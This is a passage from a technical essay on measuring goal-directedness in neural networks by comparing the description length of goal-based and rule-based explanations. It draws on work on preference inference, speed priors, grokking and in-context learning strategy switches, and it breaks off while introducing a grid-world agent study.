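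Kosoy at first thought that C couldn't just be program length, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a short description of the policy, which seemed to keep every g below some constant. Kosoy therefore defined C as a weighted sum of program length, memory use and the logarithm of running time, both for building the policy and for running it. With the logarithm, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. Kosoy later withdrew the objection, because the same definition works with program length alone. No computer program can exactly calculate the default beliefs in that version, so the best policy for them needn't be a short program, or a program at all.

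Both this definition and the description gap require a goal to be simpler than the behaviour it accounts for. But finding g means searching every possible policy for the one with the lowest C that performs as well, and nobody knows how to do that for a neural network. If C includes memory and running time, someone also has to decide how much weight each gets.

### Separating the goal from the planner

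The mouse example had one fixed planner, a route-finder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the planner is also unknown. They had in mind people, who depart from rationality in systematic ways. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so a person's planner includes all their skills and biases. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. In this setup, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

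Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. So a mouse that always reaches the cheese might want cheese, or it might want to sit in the top left corner and be very bad at getting there.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. Anyone who has a pair that fits π can recover π by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Three useless pairs come within a few bits of that limit:

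| Planner | Reward | What this means for the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and moves by habit |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move the policy makes, 0 for others | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move the policy makes, 0 for others | It hates its own moves and always picks the most hated one |

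Reversing both the reward and the planner's use of it also leaves the policy unchanged. The explanation that a mouse loves cheese and is good at getting what it loves is no simpler than the explanation that it hates cheese and is good at getting what it hates.

These results hold for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a sensible person would choose is much more complex than the useless ones. Their evidence is about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the sizes of such effects. People also disagree about what counts as rational, sometimes with their own earlier judgements. A small network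 that looks for cheese may have far fewer quirks, so the conjecture is less convincing there.

The theorem matters for the description gap even without the conjecture. If the goal-based class includes every planner, it includes one that ignores the goal and takes the next move from a table or rule. The best goal-based description is then never much longer than the direct map. Even for a mouse that only goes right, the gap would be close to zero, when it should be strongly negative.

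Holding the planner fixed solves this problem. With a planner that finds routes to reward, a reward of zero everywhere predicts behaviour no better than random guessing. A planner that minimises reward is no longer available. A reward for making particular moves is still possible, but it takes as many bits to describe as the policy, and limiting goals to places in the maze rules it out.

The drawback is that the planner may be wrong. Researchers usually assume a planner that makes random mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this assumption gives misleading results when the agent repeats the same kind of mistake. Suppose a fault makes the mouse choose wrongly in 300 of the 600 situations, and anyone who knows the fault can predict each wrong move. With a random-error planner, the description takes about 1,290 bits in total, more than the policy table's 1,200, so the gap is −90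 bits. If the planner includes the fault, which takes 40 bits to describe, the total falls to about 254 bits and the gap rises to +946.

But someone who allows a 40-bit fault has to explain why they wouldn't allow a 1,000-bit one, and a large enough fault is equivalent to the policy table. Armstrong and Mindermann call the choices that settle this "normative assumptions". They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

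The observer also has to assume something about what the system believes, because a mouse with a wrong map of its surroundings can look as if it has a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites proofs from 2025 that differences between an agent's model of the world and the real world limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals.

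Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the system can help. In their example, Alice is a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by reading Alice's algorithm, provided that its variables are named accurately.

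### A general language for rules includes every goal

The useless planners stop the gap from falling far below zero. A similar argument stops it from rising far above zero.

It depends on what counts as a direct map. The most generous answer is any computer program that takes in the situation and outputs a move, with shorter programs counting as more probable. This is the idea behind the Solomonoff prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it as

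M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p that prints something starting with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Orseau and colleagues point out that a prior this general includes an interpreter for agents, which is a program that reads a goal, works out the best plan and outputs the next move. So describing an agent as a device never costs more than describing it by its goal, plus the length of the interpreter.

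At the late checkpoint of the mouse example, the goal-based description took 433 bits and the direct map took 1,200, a gap of +767. A general programming language would also allow a direct map that finds the shortest route from the first position to the second and takes its first step 95% of the time. This map needs the same route-finder and the same record of mistakes as the goal-based description, so it also takes about 433 bits, and the gap falls to about zero. In the maze of 100 squares, a perfect mouse has a gap of more than 19,000 bits when the only direct map is the policy table, and again about zero with a general language.

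If both classes are fully general, the gap stays within some constant of zero at every checkpoint, whatever the network learns. Its sign can also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. The *invariance theorem* guarantees that switching languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents this as reassuring, since two observers could then disagree about how agent-like a system is by at most that constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, and someone could design a language that encodes their preferred explanation as the single digit 0. If the gap is no larger than the constant, the theorem can't settle which description is shorter.

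Other measures of agents are even less stable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using a universal prior, misbehaves drastically under an unlucky choice of the language that defines the prior. The paper also shows that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, is entirely subjective.

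One solution is to restrict the direct maps. In the grid world of Orseau and colleagues, a rule could use only what the triangle was facing and its last move, so it could not contain an interpreter. A positive gap then means only that the goal describes the behaviour in fewer bits than any rule of that kind does, but that may be what a developer most wants to know.

### Charging for computation

The other way out is to charge for running time, because an interpreter has to do a lot of planning and a reflex doesn't. Filan and colleagues study priors that do this, called speed priors. In one of them, a program's cost is

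|p| + log2 t,

where t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one extra bit. Under this prior, all the outputs that no program can produce within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

This weakens the argument about interpreters, because the number of bits they add is no longer constant. With four options per move, a planner that tries every sequence of n moves has to examine 4^n of them, which adds about 2n bits. Planning 30 moves ahead this way would add 60 bits to the direct map.

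The penalty for running time has to apply to both rules and goals. Orseau and colleagues noticed that if it applies to devices but not to agents' planning, everything may start to look like an agent. For example, a 100-bit rule that needs 2^30 steps scores 130 bits, 100 for its length and 30 for its running time. Someone can rewrite it as the contrived goal of doing what the rule does. If the rewriting adds 10 bits, the goal scores 110 and wins because it is lower. Their suggested remedy is to count every bit of the goal twice. The contrived goal then scores 220 bits and loses, while a genuine goal of 4 bits scores only 8. However, this doesn't always work. A 20-bit rule that runs for 2^50 steps scores 70 bits, and its contrived version scores only 60 even after doubling.

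Penalizing computation equally on both sides avoids that problem but doesn't rule out the useless planners. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy takes hardly any longer than the policy itself. A planner that checks the reward for each of the mouse's four moves might have to run the policy four times, but that adds only two bits on a logarithmic scale, and they describe a trick that avoids most of the extra time. So a penalty for computation can keep the gap from being trivially small, but the goal-based class still needs a restricted set of planners.

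The observer also chooses how many bits to add for computation time, and this choice can reverse the result even though the mouse and its moves stay the same. Suppose that at the late checkpoint the route-finder needs 2,000 steps to choose a move, while looking it up in the table takes 10. If the observer adds the logarithm of the number of steps, the goal-based description comes to 444 bits and the table to 1,203, so the gap is +759. If the observer adds one bit for every step, another measure that Armstrong and Mindermann consider, the totals are 2,433 and 1,210, and the gap is −1,223.

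Nobody could use these priors directly on a trained network. Filan and colleagues show that the prior above takes doubly exponential time to compute in general, and that no polynomial-time method exists. Practical measurements will have to use restricted classes, perhaps with a rough penalty on the number of operations.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, which is a set of arbitrary choices made by the observer. They start from a standard account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without first making an arbitrary choice.

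The observer's influence is easiest to see in the choice of boundary between a system and its surroundings. If a person uses a stick to feel their way around, the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a neural network, the boundary could include the random number generator and all the layers, or only the last few layers. Whether a system causes its own actions also depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model. Similarly, an observer could say that a fixed policy adapts because it responds to every new input, or that it doesn't because it always gives the same response to the same input.

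The condition about goals matters most here. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to dismiss these goals as meaningless.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Their weakest premise seems to be that the choices are arbitrary, because developers who monitor training have practical reasons to draw the boundary around the thing they might deploy, including its random number generator. Abel and colleagues also suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice between frames, and comparing description lengths is one way to apply that principle.

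*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of its arguments is that it is hard, in general, to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that pursues the same goal with one more condition. For example, a tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat.

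Description length gives a partial answer. An extra condition takes extra bits to state, so adding it is justified only if it improves the predictions. If the mouse ignores cream cheese and some test situations include it, "hard cheese" will score better than "cheese" as a description of the goal. If every test uses the same cheddar, "cheese" will score better only because it is shorter, and the result won't show how the mouse would treat other cheeses.

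The problem is harder with two mice in the same maze. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, the one moving away may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. Working out which requires modelling what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A goal model of the bluffing mouse that leaves out the mouse watching it would treat a clever bluff as a mistake.

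The paper concludes that such a measurement reveals a relation between a system and the framework someone used to model it. It is open to treating these measurements as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. Researchers haven't even settled what type of object a goal should be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts a view in which an agent maximises a utility function with one in which it is an active predictor with a "goal distribution", and leaves mathematicians to supply a definition of a goal precise enough to support measurement.

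### When a trend survives

One reply is that monitoring needs only a trend, and observers can agree on a trend even when they disagree on the values. A person on a platform and a person in a car driving alongside at a steady speed will disagree about how fast a train is moving, but they will agree about whether it is speeding up.

In the simplest case, two observers use the same classes of rules and goals and the same test situations, but one counts c more bits for the route-finder. Their gaps then differ by c bits at every checkpoint, so both observers see the same rises and falls. Over T recorded actions, this difference is c/T bits per action. With c = 50, that is 0.083 bits per action over 600 actions and 0.0008 bits per action over 60,000.

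The crossover does move, though, and it moves further when the gap is rising slowly. Suppose the mouse's three checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart and the gap rises steadily between them. Adding 50 bits to the route-finder delays the crossover by 65 steps, from 29 steps before the middle checkpoint to 36 steps after it. If the gap rose by only 50 bits every 1,000 steps, the same change would delay the crossover by 1,000 steps. The estimated date of a transition is therefore much more reliable when the transition is sudden than when it is gradual.

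Changing the whole language can affect the result more than changing the number of bits assigned to one term. By the invariance theorem, the length of any description changes by at most c bits, but one description may get longer while another gets shorter. The rise between two checkpoints depends on four descriptions, the best rule and the best goal at each checkpoint, so two observers' estimates of it could differ by up to 4c. If c is 50, that is 200 bits. When one observer measures a rise of 796 bits, as between the mouse's early and middle checkpoints, the other must also see a rise. When one measures a rise of only 150 bits, the other might see a fall.

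More data doesn't resolve the disagreement between observers who allow different *classes* of rules. If rules with memory save 0.2 bits per move over rules without it, the disagreement is 120 bits over 600 moves and 12,000 bits over 60,000. The disagreement may also vary during training. Suppose one observer's class contains a 900-bit rule that fits the mouse's behaviour at the middle checkpoint but not at the other two. For that observer, the gap at the middle checkpoint is −277 instead of +23, and the crossover comes 265 steps after that checkpoint. The gap still rises throughout for both observers, but only because the overall rise is so large.

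The reply fails completely if someone changes the set-up partway through training. Each row of this table describes a change that affects the gap while the underlying policy stays the same:

| Change between two measurements | Gap before (bits) | Gap after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The goal-based class starts to allow switches of goal (the triangle that changes direction, from Orseau and colleagues) | −39.9 | +49.3 |
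| The tests move from 300 situations where an imaginary mouse always goes right to 300 where it always heads for the cheese | −799 | +386 |
| The tester records the mouse's most probable move instead of drawing a move at random (middle checkpoint) | +23 | +986 |

The second row shows how wrong the results can be when checkpoints are not all tested in the same situations. The last row assumes that the best move has a 60% probability in every situation. It is an example of the boundary problem, because the weights are identical and the only question is whether the random draw counts as part of the system.

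Researchers can find out how much their choices matter by saving the recorded behaviour and scoring it again under several sets of rules, goals and penalties. For the imaginary mouse, the original set-up put the crossover 29 steps before the middle checkpoint, while the two alternatives that kept the tests fixed put it 36 to 265 steps after. Anyone relying on that crossover as a warning would have to allow for an uncertainty of about 300 steps.

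## When networks switch strategy during training

A crossover can only happen if a network starts to behave differently partway through training. Experiments on small networks show that this happens, sometimes quickly. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data.

### From a memorised table to a rule

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. Each number was input as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 12 comes after 11. The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of it right in under 1,000 steps. It did hardly better than guessing on the other half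 until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly all of that half right.

When a network trained on 25 to 30% of the entries in a table of combined permutations, removing another 1% lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Compared with most other changes to training, weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data the network needed to generalise.

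In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so a list of the training answers would take about 26,000 bits. The rule for modular addition takes a tiny fraction of that.

The network's version of the rule uses angles. It represents each number as a position on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. For inputs a and b, it scores every possible answer c by

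cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One value of k is not enough. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. The network combined five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

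Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the output and measuring the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Here, the loss is an average measure of how unlikely the network rated each correct answer. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, but deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

They then applied two measures of progress to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is calculated with only the five frequencies left in the output, so it falls as the network learns the rule. The excluded loss is calculated on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorization.

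| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The rule had therefore been forming for thousands of epochs before the network's answers to unseen sums improved. They improved suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies the solution doesn't use.

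Nobody could have calculated these two measures during the original run, because they depend on the five frequencies that the finished network uses. The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies the weights use works well for addition, while multiplication needs a measure of how strongly the weights lean towards sine or cosine. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the switch will happen. Later researchers have fitted formulas for the timing, though *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) leaves open whether a description-length argument could explain where the boundary lies.

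Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated both measurements on 29 networks that learned addition modulo 97. All had memorised their training data by step 250, but they reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums between step 6,500 and step 21,000. On average, the restricted loss had fallen halfway 1,966 steps before that point, and the excluded loss had risen halfway 1,026 steps before it. This is a smaller head start than it seems, because 3,000 steps before the 95% point, accuracy on unseen sums already averaged 16%. Anyone testing on unseen sums would have noticed the change without knowing anything about frequencies.

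Mehendale and Chopra also measured how closely the weights resemble a single wave, which doesn't require knowing the final solution. This resemblance rose before the switch in nearly every network that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never grokked.

### Measuring complexity by compressing the weights

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure that would work on any task. They estimated how many bits of information a network's weights contain by compressing the weights as far as possible and recording the file size.

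Compressing the raw weights shows almost nothing, because the file size barely changes during training. Much of what the weights store is random, left over from their starting values and from the noise of training, and random digits don't compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore discard detail that the network doesn't need before they compress:

1. Simplify each weight matrix by keeping only its strongest directions.
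2. Round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Measure the loss again, and reject this version if the loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress the accepted version with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor.
5. Try other settings for the first two steps and keep the smallest file.

The size of the final file is an upper bound on the simplified network's complexity, since a better compressor might produce a smaller file. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the raw weights. The main experiments used a tolerance of 1. For a network that gives the right answer a probability near 100% on every training example, this allows its typical probability for the right answer to fall to about 37%. This is a loose standard, but the pattern also appeared at other tolerances.

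DeMoss and colleagues applied the method to networks learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The networks' complexity rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without pressure towards simple weights became complex, stayed complex and never generalised.

The networks in the main results were trained with noise, weight decay and an explicit penalty on the number of directions their weight matrices used. That penalty favours the same kind of simplicity that step 1 looks for, so it may explain part of the fall, but it can't explain the earlier rise.

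The results also depend on how tightly the method compresses. With rounding alone, the estimates were about twice as large, and the rise and fall no longer appeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. A poor search for short rules or goals could similarly hide a change in the description gap.

A falling complexity curve is not evidence of a goal. DeMoss and colleagues measure the complexity of the network's weights, not its behaviour. When a network groks modular addition, its answers to unseen sums go from arbitrary to following a formula, so the best direct map of its behaviour gets much shorter, which lowers the description gap.

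### Whether compression causes the switch

Mehendale and Chopra tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses, as their transformers trained. In the matrix they followed most closely, effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95% accuracy, whether that happened early or late. The fall began before the 95% point, but in 28 of the 29 networks only after accuracy on unseen sums had passed 10%. This timing is evidence against the suggestion by DeMoss and colleagues that the change in complexity is the main mechanism behind grokking.

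Limiting the number of directions from the start did not bring the switch forward. The finished solution needed about 13 directions in that matrix. With a limit of 32, grokking took 14,350 steps on average, compared with 14,100 for networks built in the same way but without the limit. Tighter limits delayed grokking or prevented it. Limiting the directions in the matrix that turns input symbols into vectors prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

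So compression looks like a part or a consequence of the switch. Effective rank is only one factor in the file size that DeMoss and colleagues measured, and the file size could change a little earlier than the rank. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also found that several measures of complexity dropped together as networks generalised, but it presents the link only as a hypothesis.

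Mehendale and Chopra's results show that measuring a network's simplicity by how much of it is needed to preserve accuracy can mislead. In a simpler type of network, they counted how many of 128 directions they had to keep to preserve its accuracy. That count fell from about 110 to 65 after grokking, but preserving the outputs to within 10% took about 122 directions both before and after. The network had become more confident, so it could lose more detail before any answer changed. Recording only the mouse's most probable moves distorted its description gap in a similar way.

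Grokking doesn't require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it with two other statistical methods, linear regression and Gaussian processes. The linear example was somewhat contrived, with two training points, three misleading extra inputs and starting weights that favoured those inputs. In both kinds of model, grokking disappeared without the penalty on complexity. Miller and colleagues propose that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

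### Two predictors for one network

The closest existing template for tracking the description gap comes from research on a different kind of switch. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, defined two rival strategies in advance and compared a network with both throughout training.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied in-context learning, a network's ability to pick up a pattern from the examples in its input without changing its weights. In their simplest task, each input is a series of coloured balls drawn from one urn, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball. The training data come from a fixed collection of D urns, each with its own mix of colours. The researchers call D the task diversity.

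There are two sensible ways to do this:

- The **memorising predictor**, M, knows the mix in each of the D training urns. It works out how likely each urn is to have produced the balls so far and averages their predictions accordingly.
- The **generalising predictor**, G, knows only how urns in general come about. It counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count. With m colours, a colour that has come up k times in n draws gets a probability of (k + 1) / (n + m), the same formula as for the device rules in the grid world of Orseau and colleagues.

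Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After three reds in a row, M gives red a probability of about 90% and G gives it 80%. M's prediction is better if the balls come from one of these two urns. But suppose they come from a new urn, and the first 100 draws are 60 red and 40 blue. M then assigns nearly all its probability to the 90% urn and still gives red a probability of about 90%, while G gives it about 60%.

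The other two tasks have the same structure:

| Task | What the network has to do | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Predict the next ball | Compares the draws with the training urns | Counts the colours |
| Linear regression | Predict y from x, after seeing noisy pairs that follow one hidden linear formula | Averages over the D formulas from training | Fits a new formula to the pairs (ridge regression) |
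| Classification | Give the label of an item that is a noisy copy of one shown earlier in the input | Recalls the item's label from training | Finds similar items in the input and copies their labels |

At each checkpoint, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each predictor. If h is the network and d is a measure of distance, the relative distance is

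d_rel = (r + 1) / 2, where r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M).

d_rel is 0 when the network matches G and 1 when it matches M. For example, if the network is 0.3 from G and 0.1 from M, and G and M are 0.4 apart, then r is 0.5 and d_rel is 0.75.

For the urns, the distance is an average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences. One is the average number of extra nats needed to record one of the network's outputs using a code designed for the predictor. Subtracting one predictor's divergence in that direction from the other's gives their difference in L(D | H) per output. Relative distance is therefore close to the part of the description gap that concerns the data, but it leaves out L(H), the bits needed to state each predictor.

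Like the posterior probability in the grid world, relative distance can be misleading when neither description fits. A network equally far from both predictors scores 0.5, even if it is very far from both. To address this, Wurgaft and colleagues find the best blend of M and G for each checkpoint and compare it with the network. They apply their theory only once that blend fits well. This check serves the same purpose as comparing both description lengths with blind guessing.

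### The log odds and the crossover time

Relative distance describes what a network does. Wurgaft and colleagues also wanted to explain it, so they asked which predictor an idealised learner would favour after the same training. The learner prefers simple strategies at the start and gradually gives more weight to whichever one fits the training data better. Its log odds in favour of memorising, after N training steps on D tasks, are

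η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the log odds are the evidence from the data plus the log odds before any data. The first term is the evidence:

- ΔL(D) is the average loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks, minus that of the memorising predictor. It is normally positive, because knowing the urns helps.
- N^(1−α) reflects how slowly networks learn. An ideal learner would gain evidence in proportion to N. A network's loss typically falls towards its final value as A / N^α, and adding up these amounts over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, then 100 times as many steps count for only 10 times as much evidence.
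- γ is a constant that sets the overall rate.

The second term is the initial preference for simplicity. K is the length of the shortest program for a predictor, and a predictor's probability before any data is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β sets how strongly the network penalises complexity. The notation ΔK(D)^β stands for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β). Nobody can calculate K exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code, along with any data it needs, with four file compressors and taking the smallest result. For M, the data include the full list of urns, so K_M grows with D.

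The probability of memorising is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), and the theory predicts that the network's output will be a blend of M and G in those proportions. The crossover comes when η = 0, which means that the two terms are equal. Solving for N gives

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1 / (1−α)).

With invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.02 and a complexity term of 4, the crossover N* is (4 / 0.02)² = 40,000 steps. If more urns double the complexity term to 8, the crossover moves to 160,000 steps. More urns also make the two predictors more alike, because a long enough list of urns covers nearly every mix of colours. If that halves ΔL as well, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps. As ΔL approaches zero, the crossover may never happen.

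Under the same formula, two crossovers at the same step can differ greatly in how sudden they are. In the first example, the probability of memorising rises from 10% at step 8,100 to 90% at step 96,000. If both ΔL and the complexity term are ten times larger, N* is still 40,000, but the same rise happens between about step 35,700 and step 44,500.

The description gap and η are both log odds between two hypotheses, but they use different data. The description gap uses the network's own moves to measure which description fits the network now. The data for η are the examples the network trained on, so it predicts which strategy training should have produced.

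### How well the predictions fit

Each set of experiments had 11 training runs, with task diversity ranging from 4 to 4,096. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three numbers, α, β and γ, to the checkpoints from all 11 runs together, using 80% of the combinations of N and D and holding back the rest. They repeated this for 72 sets with different layer widths, input lengths and task sizes.

The predicted outputs matched the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression, agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 in balls and urns. The predicted probability of memorising correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in each task. Dropping any of the three parameters made the theory worse. Without α, for instance, it predicted that memorisation would take over much too quickly.

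These results are impressive for three parameters. But the held-back points came from the same grid of runs and checkpoints as the fitted ones, so predicting them is easier than forecasting the rest of an unfinished run.

The theory also predicts rapid change near the crossover, and Wurgaft and colleagues report finding it. They fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each run's relative distance and calculated how sharply the curve bends. The curves fit the measurements very closely, but any S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle and bends most on either side. The result therefore supports a concentrated change, but a smooth curve would miss any finer steps.

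The third prediction is that N* grows more than proportionally with task diversity, as it does in the invented example. The measured crossovers followed this pattern. Training for 100,000 steps was enough to show this with up to 128 urns, but Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. At those two highest settings, the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the theory predicted.

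With a constant learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), some networks stopped partway between G and M. Gradually reducing the learning rate often brought them closer to the predicted path. In one linear regression experiment, though, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start and failed when it took 5,000. Networks with wider layers memorised more readily, which appears in the formula as a smaller β, so a crossover time from a small network doesn't necessarily apply to a large one.

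The complexity estimates had to be adjusted too. In three of the classification experiments, the theory underestimated how much networks with few tasks would memorise, because the code for the two predictors compressed to about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those cases, and the fit improved. Choosing how many bits to assign to the mouse's route-finder raises the same problem, which arose in these experiments even though both strategies were fully known. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that a measure tied to the network's architecture, such as the local learning coefficient, might work better than compressed code size.

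The method can compare a network with more than two strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared a transformer with four predictors as it learned sequences in which each state depends on the one before. Two of the predictors memorised and two generalised. In each pair, one used how often each state occurs and the other used which state tends to follow which. The network's loss levelled off several times during training, close to the losses of particular predictors.

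### Why the simpler strategy can come first

In grokking, a network first memorises a long table and then replaces it with a short rule. In the urn experiments, the order was often reversed. At moderate task diversity, the networks first behaved like the simple generalising predictor, then with more training came to behave like the complicated memorising one. Researchers call this transient generalisation. The network can at first handle urns it has never seen, but it later loses much of that ability even as its performance on the training urns improves.

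The formula explains why the two cases end differently. Once a network has memorised its training sums, learning to add can hardly lower its training loss, so ΔL is close to zero and the preference for simplicity decides the outcome. For the urns, memorising lowers the training loss, so enough training outweighs that preference.

But if ΔL is close to zero, the formula favours the rule from the first step, so it can't explain why the network memorises the sums first. The order probably depends on how training searches for solutions. Training finds a memorised solution quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to replace it.

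The description gap could therefore change sign in either direction, and more than once. If a mouse trains for a very long time on a few mazes, it might seek the cheese at first and later follow memorised routes. Someone who stopped measuring after the first change of sign would miss any later ones.

The separate distances also matter here. An earlier study by Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above a certain task diversity, more training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that at 256 and 512 tasks the network was getting closer to both predictors, but faster to the memorising one, so the relative distance shifted towards memorising.

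A switch in behaviour also doesn't show that one internal mechanism has replaced another. Most explanations of transient generalisation involve competing circuits, but *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the effect in models that can't learn circuits because their internal features are fixed.

### Replacing the predictors with a goal and a rule

The grokking and in-context experiments show that networks can switch strategy and that researchers can measure the switch from behaviour alone. They don't show that a goal ever becomes the better description, because neither compares a goal with a rule. In grokking, a network that adds modulo 113 replaces one direct map from inputs to answers with another. In the in-context tasks, the memorising and generalising predictors both forecast the next item, and neither chooses actions to bring about an outcome.

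The method of fitting two rival descriptions to the same network at every checkpoint carries over to the mouse. M would become the best direct map and G the best goal-based description. The network's outputs would be its probabilities for the four moves in each of the 600 situations.

The comparison would again have to include the lengths of the descriptions, because a table with separate probabilities for every situation can match any network perfectly. The table's distance from the network would be zero at every checkpoint, so relative distance would favour the direct map throughout training, however well the goal predicted the moves.

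Wurgaft and colleagues also knew both strategies exactly, because they had designed the training data. The two predictors stayed the same at every checkpoint. For most networks, researchers would have to search for the best rule and the best goal, and either could change between checkpoints.

A designed environment would avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers could train the mouse on a fixed set of D mazes and test which describes its behaviour better, a list of routes through those mazes or "take the shortest route to the cheese." The two descriptions might predict identical moves in the training mazes, so the tests would have to include mazes the mouse had never seen.

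## A grid-world agent scored stage by stage

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a network to steer a mouse to cheese and saved copies of it throughout training. The network's behaviour changed in a few rapid steps, with long plateaus between them. They measured the network's complexity at each stage, but not the length of the best rule or the best goal. The environment is simple enough that we can work out those lengths by hand for idealised versions of the stages.

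### The mouse and its training

The mouse moves on an 11 by 11 grid with walls only around the outside. It can be on any of 121 squares and the cheese on any of the other 120, which makes 14,520 situations. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The only reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, which also ends the episode.

Elliott and colleagues varied two settings:

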